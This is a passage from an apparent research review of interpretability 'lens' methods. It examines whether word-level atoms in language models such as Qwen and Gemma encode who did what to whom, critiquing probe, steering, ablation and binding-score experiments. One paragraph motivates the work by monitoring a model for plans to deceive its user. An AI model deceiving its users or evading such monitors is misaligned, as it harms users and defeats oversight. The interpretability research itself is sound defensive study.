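The strength of the edit also needs adjusting for each model. Doubling it raised the success rate in Sonnet from 40% to 53%, but lowered it in Ouro from 38% to 7% and in Huginn from 13% to 1%. A researcher who copied the doubled strength from the Claude experiments would have concluded that swaps hardly work in Ouro and Huginn.

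The method used to count atoms can also change the result. When the models had to remember a list of words, Wang and Reid found an average of 0.7 words in Qwen's readouts when they counted by rank, and 2.0 when they used sparse decomposition. Both averages are far below the original study's figure of about 25, and neither directly measures how much Qwen remembers.

Wang and Reid also asked the three models to bring an unnamed concept to mind, and its word did not become readable in any of them. They suggest that the lens can't detect content that isn't currently influencing the next token. This explanation goes too far, because the lens matrix is a fixed average over other texts and later positions, so a reading doesn't depend on whether the model uses the content in the current prompt. In the Spanish passage, the language's name was readable even when the model was only continuing the text.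 More likely, the lens misses content stored along directions that have little consistent effect on average.

#### Selective effects in smaller models

Some of the selective effects in Claude have not appeared in smaller models. *JLence* repeated the swap of *Spanish* for *French* on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The language the models named changed as expected, but they also continued the passage in French, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had continued in Spanish.

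The project's author attributes this to model size, since smaller models may use the same directions for more purposes. The choice of which tokens to edit could also explain it. Gurnee and colleagues edited only the question's tokens, and an edit that also covers the passage and the newly written words is more likely to change the language of the continuation. Testing both versions of the edit on one model would distinguish the two explanations.

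A broad ablation was not selective either. In Gemma-2-9b-it, *JLence* compared removing 40 directions that summarize the lens with removing a matched random subspace. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 36% without the lens directions and by 32% without the random subspace. On simpler tasks, the random removal reduced performance more, by 43% compared with 17%.

This result is hard to interpret because the control itself caused damage. Removing 40 random dimensions out of 3,584 takes away only about 1% of an activation's squared length at each layer, which should do little harm. In Wang and Reid's experiments, removing ten atoms of random words left 88% to 97% of the answers intact. The large losses in Gemma may therefore reflect a fragile test more than the role of the removed directions. A fair test of model size would use several models from one family, build a lens for each, and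 choose the layers and strength on separate prompts.

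## Testing whether the atoms carry who did what to whom

"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so the atoms for *dog*, *cat* and *chase* can be active in both. A list of these atoms doesn't show which animal did the chasing. A model needs role binding for that, which is a representation that ties each participant to its role. Here the roles are the agent, which acts, and the patient, which the action affects.

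In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how concepts relate. A readout with *spider*, *legs* and *eight* shows only that the three concepts are present, though the model may organize them in a way the lens can't detect. Swapping *spider* for *ant* doesn't reveal whether it does, because the swap changes which concept is present but not its role.

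The gap matters if researchers want to use the lens to monitor a model. "The model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" involve the same concepts, but only the first is a reason to stop the model.

An intervention on role binding must keep both animals and swap their roles. After such an edit to "The dog chased the cat", the model should answer "the cat" when asked who did the chasing and "the dog" when asked who was chased. Both questions are needed because an edit that only makes the model more likely to say "cat" would pass the first and fail the second.

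### Reading roles from the atoms

*A Bag of Concepts?* tests for role binding in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last was trained to follow instructions. The sentences pair a doctor with a nurse, a teacher with a student, and a driver with a passenger. Each participant appears as agent (the one acting) and as patient (the one acted on), mentioned first and second, in four grammatical constructions. This gives 600 families of four sentences for each model. Averaging within a family cancels the effect of word order.

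The researchers first trained linear probes to tell whether a given participant was the agent or the patient. They compared the whole activation with its word part (16 atoms), the remainder, and a random subspace of 16 dimensions. At the last token of the sentence, the probes had these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
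| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Word part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Averaging could explain the poor result for the word part. A push along a direction that marks the agent would raise the score of *dog* in one context and *cat* in another, so little of its effect would remain in the average Jacobian. Words such as *attacker* and *victim* could still name roles, but the strongest atoms in these sentences were mostly tokenizer noise and grammatical terms such as *noun* and *Passive*.

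The 98% doesn't show that the models have a general code for agents. When the researchers trained a probe on two pairs of participants and tested it on the third, accuracy at the last token fell below chance for every source, including the whole activation (28%). They attribute the below-chance results to the probing setup. At the participant's own token, accuracy on a new pair was 59% to 64% with the whole activation and 51% to 52% with the word part.

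"The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" begin with the same two words. The model's activation at "doctor" depends only on those words, so it is the same in both sentences and can't encode whether the doctor gave or received treatment. With a balanced set of active and passive sentences, no probe at that token can score above 75%.

### Steering along a role direction

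For the intervention, the researchers estimated a role direction for each participant in two ways. The difference of means subtracts the participant's average activation as patient from its average activation as agent. The gradient estimator starts from a question such as "Who treated someone?" and computes how to change the activation to raise the score of the participant's name relative to the other name. It averages these gradients over sentences with both roles and scales the result to length one.

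They then steered the model by adding s c r to the activation at one token and one layer, about 75% of the way through the model. The vector r is the role direction, and the sign s is +1 to push towards agent and −1 to push towards patient. The strength c was the smallest value tried that moved the log-odds of the two names by at least 0.5 on a separate set of sentences. The main results come from pushes at the participant's own token.

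The controls were pushes of the same length along a random direction, a direction estimated with scrambled labels or signs, and the direction of someone absent from the sentence, such as a chef. Pushing along the chef's direction shows how much the measurements change when there is no role to alter.

With the gradient estimator, a push towards agent in Gemma-3-12B raised the log-odds of naming the participant as the agent by 0.94. The opposite push lowered them by 0.99, and a random push changed them by 0.01. Gemma-3-27B-IT also responded in both directions, but Qwen did not show this pattern.

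To test whether the push changed the role assignment itself, the researchers compared its effects in the two kinds of sentence. Let G be the difference between a participant's log-odds when it is the agent and when it is the patient. If a push towards agent changes the role, it should matter most in the sentence where the participant is the patient, and so shrink G. A push towards patient should shrink G from the other side. The binding score is the average reduction:

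B = −(ΔG₊ + ΔG₋) / 2

These are the results for Gemma-3-27B-IT:

| Strength c | Average shift in log-odds | Binding score | Score for an absent person's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

The score was slightly negative and close to the control at every strength, when it should have been positive. Scores for Qwen and Gemma-3-12B were also no different from the controls. The researchers conclude that the atoms carry directions that steer a model's output about roles, but not the representation it uses to assign them.

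### Why the steering result is weak evidence

The circularity objection to J-lens atoms also applies to the gradient estimator. By construction, pushing along the estimator's direction tends to make the model answer the role question with "doctor" instead of "nurse", whichever role the doctor has. The shift in reports is therefore not evidence of a direction for roles.

The binding score has a less obvious problem. For small pushes, the log-odds in a sentence with role R are approximately

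L_R(sc) ≈ L_R(0) + s c g_R + ½ c² k_R

where g_R is the slope of the response and k_R its curvature. With A for agent and P for patient, the change in G is

ΔG_s ≈ s c (g_A − g_P) + ½ c² (k_A − k_P)

Averaging over the two signs cancels every term with the slope:

B ≈ −½ c² (k_A − k_P)

To first order, the score is therefore zero for any direction. It can detect role binding only through curvature, for instance if the log-odds stop rising once the model assigns a high probability to the participant being the agent. The measurements fit this formula. Raising c from 64 to 256 made the push four times as strong and the shift in log-odds 3.8 times as large, but it made the binding score about 13 times as large, close to the factor of 16 expected for an effect proportional to c².

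The binding score can be zero even when an edit completely controls the role. Suppose a model computes the log-odds of *dog* as five times a role coordinate, which is 1 when the dog is the agent and −1 when it is the patient. The log-odds are then 5 and −5. Adding 2 to the coordinate changes them to 15 and 5, so the model outputs *dog* as the chaser for both sentences. Subtracting 2 changes them to −5 and −15, so it outputs *cat* for both. G stays at 10 after either edit, so the binding score is zero.

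A push large enough to reach the flat part of the response would avoid this problem, but the pushes in the study were probably too small. In the study's worked example, the doctor's log-odds averaged about 8.6 as agent and −1.7 as patient, a difference of about 10, while the strongest push in the table moved the log-odds by only 1.3. A simpler test would be to ask the model who was treated. A push that makes the doctor the agent should make the answer "doctor" less likely, whereas a push that only favours the word should make it more likely.

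The steering test also gives little evidence about atoms in particular, because the researchers describe no step that restricts the role directions to the J-space or measures how much of each direction lies along atoms.

### The ablation and the failed swap

Another experiment edits the atoms themselves. The researchers removed the ten strongest atoms at one token, again at about 75% of the depth. They compared the damage to role questions with the damage to a recall task, in which the model had to say which participant matched a professional cue. The deficit is the share of the log-odds margin lost on role questions minus the share lost on recall. At the participant's own token, the results were:

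| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

The damage is clear in Gemma-3-27B-IT, where the random edit was nearly the same size as the atom removal. The researchers count this as the only positive result. They set aside the similar figure for Gemma-3-12B because the role and recall tasks were not equally difficult for that model. That mismatch makes the result uncertain, but it doesn't show that there was no damage. The null result in Qwen is more convincing, because removing the atoms changed the activation about five times as much as the random edit did.

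The damage doesn't show that the atoms contain the role. To name the doctor as the agent, a model needs both the role and the doctor's identity, and the strongest atoms at "doctor" probably include *doctor* itself. Recall accuracy in Gemma-3-27B-IT remained at 92%, so the identity was not lost altogether, but the role question may need a more precise copy of it. The atoms could therefore supply the identity, with the role coming from the remainder. This would also explain why removing the atoms does damage even though a probe can hardly read the role from them.

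A check on the editing method failed in all three models. Swapping the atoms of two participants, such as *doctor* and *nurse*, should have made the model more likely to give the other name. The researchers required an increase in probability of at least 0.05, but the largest was 0.0048. Similar swaps have worked in Qwen and in a smaller Gemma model, so a likely cause is that the researchers edited only a single token at a late layer. In the Dallas experiment, even copying the whole activation at the city's token had no effect past about 70% of the model's depth. The researchers accept that their steering edits may have been too weak to affect the binding.

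### Three attempts to rule out other explanations

The researchers used two estimators so that a null result could not be blamed on a poor one, but this did not rule out that explanation. At the last token, the difference of means was unstable. Directions estimated from resampled sentences had an average cosine similarity of only 0.58 to 0.68 with the original, below the required 0.8. The gradient directions were very stable, at 0.97 or higher, but the direction the method keeps finding favours a name rather than a role.

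To rule out an artefact of the J-lens, they also used the R-lens, introduced by Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) in *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers*. The R-lens changes how the derivative passes back through the network. For instance, it treats the normalization factor as a constant, which reduces the errors that build up over many layers. On a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed *Japan* at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens.

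The R-lens still assigns one direction to each vocabulary token, so it produces the same kind of flat list, although *A Bag of Concepts?* describes it as indexing directions by relation instead of by word. Its advantage is mainly in early layers, whereas the binding tests are at 75% of the depth. The researchers ran it only on Gemma-3-27B-IT, where ablation did similar damage with the R-lens and with two versions of the J-lens. This makes an error in one lens unlikely, but it can't rule out a limitation shared by all single-word dictionaries.

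Using three models was the most successful precaution, at least for the probes, whose results barely differ between models. The interventions are less consistent. Ablation had a clear effect in one model, an uncertain effect in another and none in the third. Gemma-3-27B-IT differs from Gemma-3-12B in both size and instruction training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

### Where the binding might be

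The probes show that the remainder contains role information that the word part mostly lacks, but no experiment in the study tests whether the model uses it there. The information may also take a form that a push at one token can't change. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found little role information in the hidden units of four models, but some attention heads captured it reliably. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models find a bound entity by its position, by the word paired with it and by a direct pointer to it, all at once. If only one of these signals is changed, the others might still determine the answer.

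Other methods have changed bindings successfully. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) treats the activation at a name or an attribute as a word vector plus a binding vector that marks which items belong together. If a text says Alice lives in Laos and Bob in Peru, exchanging the binding vectors of the two names makes the model place Alice in Peru. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used two-person texts to find a small subspace for these vectors, and exchanging activations within it also worked with three people. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues edited grammatical positions in GPT-OSS-20b, for example to make it treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite. Such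 edits succeeded 98% of the time. When they edited only the target word's token, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but changing its grammatical position worked much less often.

That last result gives a specific reason to distrust a null result from pushing at a single token. But none of these experiments swaps agent and patient, and none separates the word part from the remainder. A direct test would swap the roles of the dog and the cat at every token that carries them, while clamping the word coordinates at their original values. If the model then reversed its answers to both questions, it would be using a binding that the atoms don't carry. If the clamp prevented the reversal and clamping unrelated atoms did not, the binding would depend on the atoms, even though a list of their labels doesn't show it.
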